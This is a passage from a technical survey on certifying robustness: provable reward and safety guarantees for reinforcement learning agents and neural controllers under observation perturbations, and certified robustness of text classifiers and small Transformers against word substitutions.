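Kumar and colleagues also attacked agents without a defence, using the attack budget only at steps where a wrong action would greatly reduce the agent's reward, judged by the gap in Q-values. In Cartpole and one-round Pong, the reward guaranteed to the smoothed agent under even the worst possible attack was higher than the reward the undefended agent earned under this one. Smoothing therefore clearly helped in these two games. Kumar and colleagues do not claim the same for Freeway and Mountain Car.

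The size of this advantage in Cartpole depends partly on how easy the undefended agent is to attack. An agent that used five successive observations was much easier to attack than one that used only the latest, probably because its network had 20 inputs instead of four.

Smoothed agents earned far more under attack than their certificates guaranteed. The guarantees may be pessimistic for these games, or the attack may have been weak. The attack averages Q-values over 128 noisy copies of an observation to predict what the agent will do, but the agent acts on a single noisy copy, so the prediction can be wrong.

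Certifying a policy takes less time than training it. On one graphics processor, a noisy episode took about half a second in one-round Pong and 1.4 seconds in Freeway, so 10,000 episodes take a little over an hour for Pong and just under four hours for Freeway. Training took 11 hours for Pong and 14 hours for Freeway.

### Why long games lose their guarantee

Policy smoothing failed on a full game of Pong, which ends when one player scores 21 goals. The reward it guaranteed was no longer higher than the undefended agent's reward under attack.

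B covers the whole episode, so protecting against changes of a fixed size at every step takes a larger budget in a longer game. For changes of length 0.1, the required budget is √(100 × 0.1²) = 1 in a game of 100 steps, 2 in a game of 400 and 3 in a game of 900. With σ = 1 and a win rate of 0.95 under noise, the guaranteed win rates for these three lengths are 0.74, 0.36 and 0.09. Adding noise could offset this, but σ would have to grow with the square root of the number of steps, and a longer game doesn't make the agent any better at handling noisy observations.

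The bound is also too pessimistic for a game made up of separate rounds, because the proof does not use that structure. The bound allows for the worst case, a game in which a single change can ruin all later rewards. In Pong, only the paddle positions and the ball's momentum carry over from one round to the next, so a change in one round has little effect on the others.

### Training for a larger guarantee

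Training with Gaussian noise teaches agents to cope with noisy observations but doesn't directly reward a larger certified budget. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) adds such an incentive. The largest budget at which a given return is still guaranteed comes from a search over sampled episodes, so gradient descent can't optimize it directly. CAMP instead widens the gap at each step between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions, which makes the agent's choice harder to change.

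The penalty for a narrow gap is

λ · max(0, η − gap),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and η is the target gap. If the two Q-values are 10 and 9 and η is 4, the penalty is 3λ. In practice, η is the difference between the largest and smallest Q-values in the current batch of training data.

Adding this penalty to ordinary Q-learning inflated the Q-values and made training unstable. CAMP therefore trains two networks. The reference network learns Q-values in the usual way from noisy observations. The primary network, which becomes the agent, is trained to imitate the reference network's preferences among actions while the penalty widens its gaps. CAMP also uses the reference network to check that the action the primary network rates highest really is the better one.

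After training, Wang and colleagues certify the agent with policy smoothing, again using 10,000 episodes. The theory that links the gap to the certified budget involves several approximations, but an error there could only make training less effective, not make a certificate false.

CAMP's largest gain was in the version of Cartpole with five successive observations. At σ = 0.4, its certified return was double that of an agent trained with noise alone, for budgets between 0.2 and 1.0. CAMP also clearly outperformed noise-only training in Highway, a driving simulation, but its gains in the Atari games Pong, Freeway and Bank Heist were smaller. It roughly doubled the training time in most tasks, for example from 14.6 to 29.8 hours for Freeway. CAMP works only with discrete actions.

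It is less clear why CAMP helps. As evidence that CAMP widens the gaps, Wang and colleagues report the smallest gap each Cartpole agent had in 10,000 games. This minimum was zero for agents trained with noise alone and at most 0.0002 for CAMP agents. The difference is too small to explain a doubled return, and the average gap would have been more informative.

The Atari tests also show that the certified budgets are small. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the noise levels were 0.05 and 0.1. An attack that changes every pixel by one brightness step in each of 100 frames has a total length of about 3.3, or 33 times the larger noise level. Like CROP, policy smoothing therefore guarantees practically nothing against the attack that SA-DQN's Pong agent provably withstands. It is better suited to concentrated attacks. A budget of 0.1 allows a change of 25 brightness steps to one pixel in one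 frame, which is far outside the set that SA-DQN's certificates cover.

### Comparing whole distributions of episodes

In *ReCePS*, Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023) bound the mean reward without going through separate reward levels. They treat an attack as a change in the probability distribution over whole episodes, from p without an attack to q with one. They measure this change with an f-divergence, the average of f(q/p) over episodes drawn from p, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The noise and the attacker's budget set a limit D on the divergence. The certificate is the lowest mean reward of any distribution whose divergence from p is at most D.

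There are infinitely many such distributions, but convex duality reduces the search to two numbers, ν > 0 and η. The certificate is the largest value of

ν [η − E f\*(η + D − J/ν)].

Here J is the total reward of a noisy episode without an attack, E is the average over such episodes, and f\*(x) is the largest value of xy − f(y) over all positive y. Every permitted choice of ν and η gives a valid lower bound, so Mu and colleagues can use 1,000 episodes to choose them and 10,000 new episodes to compute a bound that holds with 99% confidence.

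The choice of f strongly affects the guarantee. With f(x) = |x − 1|/2, the divergence is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q assign to any event. For a Gaussian shifted by B, it equals 2Φ(B/2σ) − 1, which is 0.38 when B equals σ. For a win rate of 0.95, this guarantees only 0.57 after the shift, whereas policy smoothing guarantees 0.74. The total variation bound is lower because it allows distributions that no shift of the noise could produce. For ℓ2 budgets, ReCePS uses the hockey-stick divergence, which has an adjustable parameter and fits Gaussian shifts more closely.

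In tests on Cartpole and Freeway, ReCePS gave higher guarantees than policy smoothing at larger budgets, especially in Freeway. The difference shrank as σ increased. Once the episodes were available, computing the bound for one budget in Cartpole took 0.016 seconds with ReCePS and 0.039 seconds with policy smoothing. In Freeway, it took 0.03 seconds with either method.

Mu and colleagues argue that policy smoothing loses information by dividing the reward into levels, but this can't fully explain the measured advantage over policy smoothing. In the least favourable one-step game, the reward can have many levels and fall steadily as the first coordinate rises. An attacker who raises that coordinate by B then reduces the probability of reaching each level to exactly its guaranteed value. So if the reward distribution under noise were known exactly, no valid method using only this distribution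 could guarantee a higher mean for all games. The measured advantage must therefore come from how the two methods handle a limited number of episodes or reward levels. The measurements fit this explanation, because sampling margins lower policy smoothing's guarantee most when B is large compared with σ.

ReCePS also gives certificates for an ℓ1 budget, which limits the sum of the absolute changes to all observed values. The ℓ2 length of a change is never larger than its ℓ1 length, so policy smoothing's certificate for an ℓ2 budget of B also holds for an ℓ1 budget of B. Because ReCePS uses total variation for the ℓ1 budget, it would guarantee 0.57 in the example above, while policy smoothing would still guarantee 0.74.

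Its certificate for altered actions covers a different attacker, who replaces a limited number of the agent's actions after the agent has chosen them. The certificate requires the agent to take the worst action with a fixed probability at each step, both in training and in use. In Cartpole, a higher probability made the agent more robust to this attack.

### Guarantees that penalize bad episodes

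A guaranteed mean can hide very bad episodes. An agent that always earns 0.5 has the same mean as one that earns 0 half the time and 1 otherwise. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extend ReCePS to a measure that favours the steadier agent,

(1/β) ln E[exp(βJ)],

where a negative β expresses aversion to risk. At β = −0.6, the steady agent scores 0.5 and the other 0.43. For β close to zero, the measure is roughly the mean plus β/2 times the variance.

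Their derivation assumes that the attacker alters only the first observation, which on its own would exclude attackers who act later. For ℓ2 budgets, the adaptive lemma justifies this assumption by showing that a change to the first observation is the worst case. Policy smoothing could also provide such a certificate directly, because it bounds the probability of reaching each reward level and therefore any measure that rises with the reward.

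The more novel result is that moderate risk aversion in training improved even the guarantee on mean reward. Li, Panda and Xiang trained agents with different degrees of risk aversion in Lunar Lander (a simulated spacecraft landing), Cartpole and a machine maintenance task, then certified each agent for both its mean reward and risk-averse measures. In Lunar Lander, the guaranteed mean rose as the training value of β went from −0.3 to −0.7, and fell at −0.8. The other two tasks showed a similar rise and fall.

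The maintenance task suggests a reason. A machine wears from 0 to 10, and a repair costs 2, or 5 once the wear reaches 9. The best policy is to repair the machine once its wear passes a threshold, and risk-averse agents learn a lower threshold. A badly worn machine is then far above the threshold, so a false reading is less likely to prevent a repair. An agent that is too risk-averse repairs machines that are still in good condition, and the extra cost outweighs the added safety.

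The Lunar Lander evidence is weaker at large budgets. The noise level was 0.05, and the budgets ran up to 1, which is 20 times the noise. At a budget of six times the noise, even an agent that won all of 10,000 test episodes would have a guaranteed win rate below 1%. Beyond that point, any valid bound is close to the lowest reward an episode can produce, and sampling measures such rare outcomes poorly. The maintenance task's results are more reliable because its noise level was 0.5, so a budget of 1 was only twice the noise.

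## Certifying a controller together with the system it controls

Policy smoothing needs no knowledge of the system an agent controls, so its guarantee has to hold even for the least favourable system. Engineers often have equations that describe the system, such as how a pendulum swings or how a drone responds to its rotors. With these they can prove that a controller brings the system back to its target from every starting state in some region. Such a proof can hold for unlimited time, even if an attacker changes every sensor reading by a small amount.

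### A system with one variable

Consider a system whose state x is its position relative to a target at zero. The next state is 1.2x + u, where u is the control, so without control the distance from zero grows by 20% per step. The controller sets u = −0.7(x + e), where e is an observation error of at most ε in size, chosen by an attacker. The next state is then

1.2x − 0.7(x + e) = 0.5x − 0.7e.

The next state's distance from zero is at most 0.5|x| + 0.7ε, which is less than |x| whenever |x| exceeds 1.4ε. With ε = 0.1, a system that starts at 1 is within 0.57 of zero after one step, 0.36 after two and 0.25 after three, and the bound approaches 0.14 as the steps continue. An attacker who always chooses e = −0.1 can hold the system at 0.14, so no smaller long-run bound is possible with this controller.

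The attacker may use the full error at every step, for an unlimited number of steps. Under policy smoothing, this attack would need a budget that grows with the length of the episode, and the guarantee would eventually disappear. Here the controller halves the effect of earlier errors at each step, so they can't build up.

The state x = 0 is an equilibrium, meaning the system stays there unless disturbed. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system converges to the equilibrium. In the example this is the whole line, but real motors have limited strength. If u can be at most 1 in size, the controller can't pull the system back from beyond 5, because the next state is at least 1.2x − 1, which is larger than x. Without observation errors, the region of attraction is then the set of states between −5 and 5.

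### The condition to prove

With several variables, the distance from the target may rise for a while even though the system is settling down. Proofs therefore use a Lyapunov function V, named after the mathematician who introduced the idea in 1892. It is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else, and it must fall at every step:

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x),

where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. In the example, |x| is such a function.

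The condition only has to hold inside a set that the system cannot leave. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, choose a box B of states around the equilibrium and define S as the states in B where V is below some level ρ. They then prove that, from every state in S, V falls as required and the next state is still in B. The next state therefore also has V below ρ, so it lies in S and the same argument applies again. This makes S a certified part of the region of attraction. For the motor of limited strength, V = |x| and κ = 0.05 certify the states up to 4, because 1.2x − 1 ≤ 0.95x holds up to x = 4. A smaller κ would bring the certified limit closer to the true limit of 5.

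Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN check conditions over boxes, but S usually has a curved border. Earlier methods proved that V falls everywhere in B and then took the largest level set of V that fits inside B. Yang, Dai and colleagues give an example with two variables in which the whole square B qualifies, but the earlier approach certifies only the circle inside it, which covers 79% of its area. In six dimensions, the corresponding ball would fill 8% of the box.

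Their alternative is to verify that every x in B satisfies at least one of these conditions:

- V(x) ≥ ρ
- V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), and the next state is in B

States outside S satisfy the first condition, so they don't have to meet any others. For a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors, here moving in a vertical plane), a proof was possible only with this change. The earlier condition requires every state in the box to converge to the equilibrium, and a simple attack kept finding states that violated it during training.

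### Training with counterexamples

The controller and V are trained together, and both are incorrect at first. Whether V is a neural network or a quadratic function, its formula includes a term that is positive everywhere except at the equilibrium, so only the conditions on the next state need a proof.

Each round of training starts from many random states in the box and uses gradient steps to move them towards the worst violation of the condition. These states join a collection of counterexamples, and the training adjusts the controller and V to remove the violations. A second term in the training objective enlarges S by lowering V below ρ at states that S should contain. A third term keeps the network weights small, which makes the later proof easier. Training begins with a small box and gradually enlarges it.

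Earlier work also trained on counterexamples but used a slow, exact solver to find them. Yang, Dai and colleagues found that the fast attack was enough, and ran the verifier only after training. By contrast, the Atari agents that Zhang and colleagues trained against attacks had no certified actions. One likely reason for the difference is that the controllers here are small, with two to four layers of eight neurons. Another is that the verifier keeps splitting the problem when its first bound is too loose, while the quick method used for the Atari agents did not.

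### Splitting the state space

α,β-CROWN treats the controller, the equations of motion and V as one long calculation and bounds its result over the whole box. Its branch and bound here splits the box itself, one variable at a time, instead of separating cases by the sign of a neuron. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial from May 2026, describe a common rule for choosing where to cut. The verifier multiplies the width of the box along each variable by the slope of the bound in that direction, and cuts where the product is largest. A graphics processor can check tens of thousands of pieces at once.

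The pieces next to the equilibrium are the hardest to verify, because V and its required decrease both approach zero there and even a slightly loose bound is inconclusive. Yang, Dai and colleagues changed the splitting rule to favour cuts at the equilibrium. For systems that change continuously in time, the tutorial leaves out a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium. The proof then shows that the system reaches this neighbourhood and stays there, but not that it converges to the equilibrium. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) presents a method that proves convergence as well.

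Yang, Dai and colleagues repeat the verification for different values of ρ to find the largest certified region. For each system, the table gives the time they report and the box in which they looked for a certified region.

| System | Information the controller receives | Variables in the proof | Limits of the box | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Full state | 2 | ±12 in both variables | 33 seconds |
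| Vehicle following a path | Full state | 2 | ±3 in both variables | 39 seconds |
| Quadrotor | Full state | 6 | ±0.75 in position, ±90° in tilt | 1.1 hours |
| Pendulum | Angle only | 4 | ±72° in angle | 94 seconds |
| Quadrotor | Six distance readings | 8 | ±0.1 m in height, ±36° in tilt | 8.9 hours |

The certified regions lie inside these boxes. Yang, Dai and colleagues plot them but do not state their volumes. For the pendulum and the vehicle with full state information, the new regions contain those of three earlier methods.

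They also ran their verifier on controllers trained with an earlier tool based on mixed-integer programming. Verification took 129 seconds instead of 448 for a pole balanced on a cart, and 217 seconds instead of 1,935 for a simple aircraft model with six variables. They found an error in the earlier tool's code. It should have checked every state in which at least one variable was 0.1 or more from its target, but it checked only states in which all six were, so it missed about 47% of the box. After its developers fixed the error, the tool could no longer train a controller for the aircraft successfully.

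### Control from sensor readings alone

A real controller rarely has access to the full state. The controllers in the last two rows of the table have to estimate it from sensor readings, and Yang, Dai and colleagues describe them as the first such neural controllers with a formal proof of stability.

A second network, the observer, maintains the estimate. At each step, the known equations predict the next state from the current estimate. The observer then corrects this prediction based on the difference between the actual sensor reading and the reading the estimate implies. If the two readings match, the correction is zero. The proof must cover both the true state and the error in the estimate, which doubles the number of variables.

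The pendulum's controller receives only the angle, and its motor can produce only a third of the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal, so it can hold the pendulum still only within about 19 degrees of upright. Earlier proofs for pendulums with full state information allowed motors 24 times as strong. The quadrotor has to fly one metre above the ground, using six laser distance measurements with a range of five metres. Its box is small, so the certificate covers only starting heights within 10 centimetres of the target. In simulations, the controller also recovered from most states in the box that lay outside the certified region.

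These certificates allow for a wrong initial estimate but assume that every sensor reading is exact. They therefore do not cover the attackers described in the previous two sections, who falsify observations at every step.

### Allowing for disturbances and wrong equations

Li, Zhong and colleagues give a condition that does cover such attackers. Let w be a disturbance, such as an observation error, and let ψ(w) measure its effect, with v as the largest possible value. The condition becomes

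V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w).

If this holds whenever V(x) ≤ ρ, the next state always stays in the box, and v is at most κρ, then V can never rise above ρ. In the one-variable example, V is |x|, κ is 0.5 and v is 0.7ε, so the smallest possible ρ is 1.4ε, as before. The verifier now has to check every combination of state and disturbance, so each sensor the attacker can falsify adds another variable to split.

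The proof can account for errors in the equations in the same way. If the true next state in the example may differ from the formula by up to m, the threshold rises from 1.4ε to 1.4ε + 2m. This requires a reliable value for m. The certificates in the table don't allow for such errors, so a large enough one would invalidate them. If the distance to the target grew by 70% per step without control, rather than 20%, the example's controller would never bring the system closer to the target, even with perfect observations.

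Ladner and colleagues explain that the Lyapunov stability benchmark in the 2026 verification competition replaces a quadrotor's equations with a small neural network trained to approximate them. This way, the tools don't have to handle sines and cosines. A successful proof is therefore about the network, and it applies to the quadrotor only if someone also bounds the difference between the two.

α,β-CROWN can verify more kinds of properties than it could in 2024. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) extended it to continuous-time systems, where the proof needs bounds on the derivatives of V. The tutorial also covers barrier functions, which prove that a system never leaves a safe set, whether or not it settles at a target. Training has improved too. The verifier's bounds are differentiable, so a training method can use them directly instead of counterexamples.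 It can also split any box where the proof still fails. A quadrotor controller trained this way was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

The number of variables remains the main obstacle. Dividing each variable's range into 10 parts gives 100 boxes for two variables and 100 million for eight. The verifier avoids most of this work by splitting ranges only where necessary, but Yang, Dai and colleagues call the eight variables they reached "moderate" and leave camera images to future work. More recent papers also study small systems. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) certifies a controller for a three-variable system that levitates an iron ball, and *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) leaves higher-dimensional systems to future work.

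### Learning the equations and bounding the reward

Contact with the ground makes a walking robot's equations of motion hard to write down. *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) presents CAROL, a method that trains a neural network to predict the next state and trains the policy along with it. CAROL certifies the total reward over a fixed number of steps instead of convergence to a target.

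Abstract interpretation is a technique for running a calculation on sets of values at once, and bound propagation is one form of it. CAROL applies it to the cycle of observation, action and next state. Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri illustrate this with a system whose state s starts at 1 and becomes s + a after action a. The reward at each step is also s + a, and the policy sets a equal to the observed state. Without an attack, the total reward over two steps is 2 + 4 = 6.

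Suppose each observation can be wrong by up to 0.5. The first action then lies in [0.5, 1.5], so the first reward and the next state both lie in [1.5, 2.5]. The second observation and action both lie in [1, 3], so the second reward lies in [2.5, 5.5]. The total reward is therefore at least 4, whatever the attacker does. The true next state can also vary at random, so CAROL samples the random part and averages the resulting bounds.

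Errors in the learned model affect this calculation at every step. Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri measure how far the model's predictions are from the true next states and choose a margin that covers 90% of cases. CAROL widens every predicted range by this margin. The guaranteed chance that every prediction stays within the margin falls to 35% over 10 steps and 12% over 20. Their theorem therefore subtracts a further penalty from the certified reward, and this penalty can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The bounds they plot include the margin but not the penalty.

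The theorem also assumes that the 90% figure holds in every state. The measurements come from states the robots visited in recorded runs, but an attacker may push a robot into states that are rare in those runs, where the model could be much less accurate.

Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri tested CAROL on four simulated robots, Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant. A full episode lasts 1,000 steps, but the bounds were no longer useful after 10 steps for Ant and 20 for HalfCheetah. Even these short certificates covered only errors of up to 1/255 in each observed value, about 13 to 19 times smaller than the errors used in training. The researchers attribute Ant's particular difficulty to its high-dimensional state. Policies from other robust training methods had worse certified rewards. Under an attack with errors as large as those used in training, CAROL's Ant policy still earned an average reward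 of 5,362, compared with 406 for the method CAROL builds on.

The learned model is probably not the main reason for the short horizons. When Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri repeated the calculation as if the model were perfect, the bounds rose but the overall pattern changed little. Looseness in the bounds also accumulates from step to step, as the one-variable example shows. If x lies in [−1, 1] and there are no observation errors, the next state is 0.5x, which lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. Plain interval arithmetic bounds 1.2x and −0.7x separately and gives [−1.9, 1.9]. After 10 steps, this range would grow to about ±613, while the true state would be within 0.001 of zero. CAROL trains with plain intervals but computes its final certificates with a tighter linear relaxation. A Lyapunov proof avoids this accumulation because it only has to bound a single step.

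### The largest error that cannot cause a crash

A guaranteed reward can still allow a collision if the agent earns enough elsewhere. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik, 2022) therefore certifies safety separately from reward. Its algorithm, TASC, looks for the largest change to each camera image that cannot lead the agent into an unsafe state within a given number of steps.

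The agent drives a simulated car. One network estimates the positions of other vehicles from an image, and a second computes a Q-value for each action from those positions. For a given budget, TASC bounds the positions the first network could output, then the Q-values the second could compute from them. An action counts as possible if its highest Q-value is at least as large as every other action's lowest.

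Like CROP's search, TASC raises the budget step by step and follows every possible action in a simulator, but it checks for unsafe states instead of adding up rewards. If any branch leads to a collision or brings the car within one distance unit of another vehicle, TASC returns the previous budget.

The number of branches can grow exponentially, as in CROP's search. But in tests on three driving scenarios, TASC explored less than 5% of all sequences for short horizons and less than 0.001% for 15 steps, because few actions were possible at most steps and the search could stop at the first unsafe state. Agents with no special training, or with ordinary training against attacks, received no meaningful certificates. A training method that used provable bounds on both networks gave the best balance between certified safety and reward.

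TASC needs a simulator but no equations, and the number of state variables doesn't directly increase the number of branches. It can therefore handle images, which Lyapunov proofs are far from being able to do. High-dimensional images can still loosen the bounds on the estimated positions, so more actions count as possible. Each certificate also covers only one starting state and at most 15 steps in these tests, whereas a Lyapunov certificate covers a whole region for unlimited time.

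Mistakes in the estimated positions don't invalidate the certificate, because TASC runs the actual networks on the simulated images and checks safety against the true positions. But mistakes in the simulator do invalidate it, because the guarantee doesn't allow for any. The guarantee also requires a deterministic world. In the highway scenario, the other vehicles drove at constant speed, so a certificate computed there doesn't cover a driver who brakes.

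## Certifying text classifiers against word substitution by bounding the network

An attacker can shift a sensor reading slightly, but can change a text classifier's input only by replacing words. The number of possible replacements is finite, so in principle one could certify a sentence by testing every variant, but this can take too long. If each word of a ten-word sentence has eight permitted substitutes, each position has nine options and the sentence has 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, variants. Testing them all at 1,000 per second would take about 40 days.

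Longer texts have too many variants to check each one. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) studied classifiers that label IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. Under its substitution rules, the median review had about 10³¹ variants. In one review, whose writer had "found" a movie worse than another, replacing that word with "discovered" changed an ordinary classifier's label from negative to positive.

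### Drawing a box around the substitutes

The attacker in this study may replace every word of a review at once. Jia and colleagues choose the permitted substitutes for each word from its eight nearest neighbours in a set of embeddings designed to keep antonyms far apart. They exclude neighbours that are too distant or that make the text much less probable according to a language model.

Giving a word and all its substitutes the same embedding would stop substitutions from having any effect, but it would also leave the classifier unable to distinguish many words with different meanings. Substitutes form chains in which each word is close to the next but the two ends have different meanings. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, 19,122 would end up with the same embedding, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

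Jia and colleagues instead draw a box around the embeddings of each word and its substitutes. Suppose "good" has the embedding (1.0, 0.2), and its substitutes "great" and "fine" have (1.4, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.5). The smallest box containing all three runs from 0.8 to 1.4 in the first coordinate and from 0.1 to 0.5 in the second. They then propagate the boxes through the network using interval bounds. Ten boxes cover all 3.5 billion variants of the ten-word sentence, because every variant takes one point from each box.

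A box also contains points that match no word, such as (1.4, 0.5), and these loosen the bounds. The network therefore has an extra layer, trained to keep the boxes tight, that adjusts the embeddings before the boxes are drawn. Without this layer, Jia and colleagues couldn't train a convolutional network with more than 52.2% certified accuracy. Training minimizes a mixture of the ordinary error and an upper bound on the worst error within the boxes. It starts with small boxes, enlarges them gradually, and takes two to four times as long as ordinary training.

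The best network reached 74.2% certified accuracy on 1,000 test reviews. An attack that searched for harmful substitutions reduced its accuracy to 75.0%, so its true accuracy against the worst substitutions lies between these two figures. With ordinary training, the same kind of network had 0.1% certified accuracy and 7.9% accuracy under attack. Data augmentation, which added four random variants of each review to the training data, gave 0.3% and 35.2%. The low certified figures may partly reflect loose bounds, so the augmented network's true accuracy against the worst substitutions could be anywhere in that range.

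Certified training lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%. But checking the certificates for all 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the attack took more than three hours.

### Limiting how many words change

An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed may change only a few words. A box around every word is then far too large, because it includes sentences in which every word has changed. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) uses a smaller region for an attacker who can make at most δ substitutions.

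The method starts with all the sentences that differ from the original by one substitution. For ten words with eight substitutes each, there are 80. It multiplies the difference between each sentence's embeddings and the original's by δ, then adds the result to the original to get 80 stretched points. The region consists of all weighted averages of the original and the stretched points. It contains every sentence with δ substitutions, because such a sentence is the plain average of δ stretched points. If the first layer is linear apart from a function like ReLU, its highest and lowest values over the region occur at these 81 points, so the method only has to run that layer 81 times.

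Suppose a first-layer neuron sums contributions from ten words, and each substitution can shift the sum by at most 0.2. Boxes around all ten words allow a shift of up to 2, while a region limited to three substitutions allows at most 0.6.

Huang and colleagues tested this on sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of short extracts from film reviews. One attacker could replace up to three words with synonyms, and another could make up to three typing errors, each replacing a character with one from a neighbouring key. Each sentence had at most 5,136 variants with changed words and about 1.4 million with changed characters, so the researchers could also check every variant directly. The table gives accuracy on unaltered sentences, accuracy under an attack that uses gradients, and the share of sentences for which the classifier gets every variant right.

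| Training | Words: unaltered / attacked / every variant | Characters: unaltered / attacked / every variant |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.8% / 71.3% / 69.8% | 79.8% / 36.5% / 10.3% |
| Data augmentation | 85.4% / 72.7% / 71.6% | 79.8% / 37.8% / 13.7% |
| Training on attacks | 85.0% / 76.8% / 74.6% | 79.0% / 74.9% / 25.8% |
| Training with bounds | 81.7% / 77.2% / 76.5% | 74.2% / 73.1% / 73.1% |

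For typing errors, the network trained on attacks looked slightly more robust than the one trained with bounds, but the full check found that the attack-trained network failed on most sentences. In one example the attack missed, changing "seen" to "sern" reversed the answer. For synonyms, training with bounds had only a small advantage. The benefit of training with bounds seems to depend on the number of variants, which was also enormous in Jia and colleagues' tests.

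The full check becomes too slow as the number of allowed changes δ grows, but interval bounds take the same time for any δ. The bounds certified nearly as many sentences as the full check for the network trained with them to resist typing errors, but they were very loose for networks trained in other ways.

### Why attention is harder to bound

Huang and colleagues used shallow convolutional networks. Transformers instead process text through attention. For each word, an attention layer computes three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. To update a word, the layer scores it against every word in the text by multiplying its query by that word's key, coordinate by coordinate, and adding up the results. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The updated word's new vector is the weighted average of all the values.

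An ordinary layer multiplies uncertain inputs by fixed numbers, but attention multiplies uncertain numbers by each other. It does this first with the queries and keys, which both depend on the input, and again with the attention weights and the values.

Suppose a number e between −1 and 1 describes a change to the input. One coordinate of a query is q = 2 + 0.5e, and the matching coordinate of a key is k = 2 − 0.5e. Their product is 4 − 0.25e², which lies between 3.75 and 4. Intervals give only the separate ranges of q and k, both 1.5 to 2.5, so they allow any product from 2.25 to 6.25.

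Softmax loosens the bounds further. If two scores can each range from −1 to 1, either weight can range from 0.12 to 0.88. Interval bounds then allow both weights to be 0.88 at once, even though the weights must add up to 1.

Jia and colleagues derived interval rules for both operations and used them to train a small model with attention that decides whether one sentence follows from another. The model reached 72.4% certified accuracy. A Transformer stacks several attention layers, and if it was not trained with these bounds, they quickly become too loose to be useful.

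### Linear bounds for products and softmax

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, applied linear relaxation to Transformers for the first time. Their bounds on a product follow from the fact that two non-negative numbers have a non-negative product. In the example, neither q − 1.5 nor k − 1.5 can be negative. Multiplying them gives

qk ≥ 1.5q + 1.5k − 2.25.

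In the same way, q − 1.5 and 2.5 − k give the upper bound

qk ≤ 2.5q + 1.5k − 3.75.

Both bounds are linear in q and k, so we can replace q and k with their formulas in terms of e. The lower bound becomes 3.75, and the upper bound becomes 4.25 + 0.5e, which is at most 4.75. This shrinks the range from [2.25, 6.25] to [3.75, 4.75].

For softmax, Shi and colleagues bound each exponential between two straight lines, add up the exponentials, and bound the reciprocal of the sum between two more lines. They then use the product rule again to multiply each exponential by that reciprocal.

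Tracing each bound back through every earlier layer would give the tightest results. But attention connects every word to every other word, so the number of connections to trace grows with the square of the sentence length. Shi and colleagues shorten this by expressing the output of each attention layer directly in terms of the altered embeddings. In a test on smaller models, their method took 24 to 27 seconds instead of 140 to 181 and gave almost the same radii.

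In the main tests, the attacker could move the embedding of one word by a limited ℓ2 distance. The Transformers had one to three layers and classified either Yelp reviews or SST sentences. For comparison, Shi and colleagues also tried every word in the vocabulary to find the nearest substitute that changed the classification. The table gives averages over 10 sentences per model.

| Layers | Yelp: certified radius | Yelp: distance to nearest word that changes the answer | SST: certified radius | SST: distance to nearest word that changes the answer |
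|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.483 | 1.005 | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| 2 | 0.149 | 1.103 | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| 3 | 0.072 | 1.090 | 0.173 | 0.590 |

On Yelp, plain intervals certified a radius of only 0.0003 for a one-layer network and less than a billionth for a three-layer one. The linear bounds certified much larger radii, but these also shrank as layers were added, from 48% to 7% of the distance to the nearest harmful word. That distance didn't shrink, so most of the decline probably comes from looser bounds rather than less robust models.

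### Tighter bounds and exact answers

DeepT, a verifier that Bonaert and colleagues introduced in 2021, describes the possible values with zonotopes. A zonotope is a centre plus several fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own unknown number between −1 and 1. Quantities that depend on the same unknown stay linked. In the example, q and k share the unknown e, so a zonotope can give the exact range of their product, 3.75 to 4.

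Products and other non-linear steps add new unknowns, so the description grows from layer to layer. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) explains that DeepT reduces the number of unknowns to save time. DeepT also uses the fact that softmax weights add up to 1, which rules out impossible cases such as two weights both being 0.88.

Liao and colleagues compute the exact distance to the nearest input that changes the answer. They write the whole network as an optimization problem for a general-purpose solver. The solver can handle products but not the exponentials in softmax, so they replace softmax with sparsemax, which is piecewise linear. For scores of 2 and 0, softmax gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12, while sparsemax gives 1 and 0.

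The networks had only about 1,600 neurons and processed driving data rather than text. They predicted from ten time steps whether a car was about to leave its lane, and the attacker could change only the last step. Even so, the solver took an average of 2,367 seconds per case for a one-layer Transformer, with some runs stopped after an hour. Tighter starting intervals and a search that moves outwards from the original input cut the average to 223 seconds.

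Exact answers allow a fair comparison between architectures, because looser bounds can't make a network appear less robust. Liao and colleagues compared five Transformers with five simpler networks of similar size, testing each on 20 inputs. At a budget of 0.01, the simpler networks were robust in all 100 cases and the Transformers in 69 of 100, although Transformers were generally more accurate on this task.

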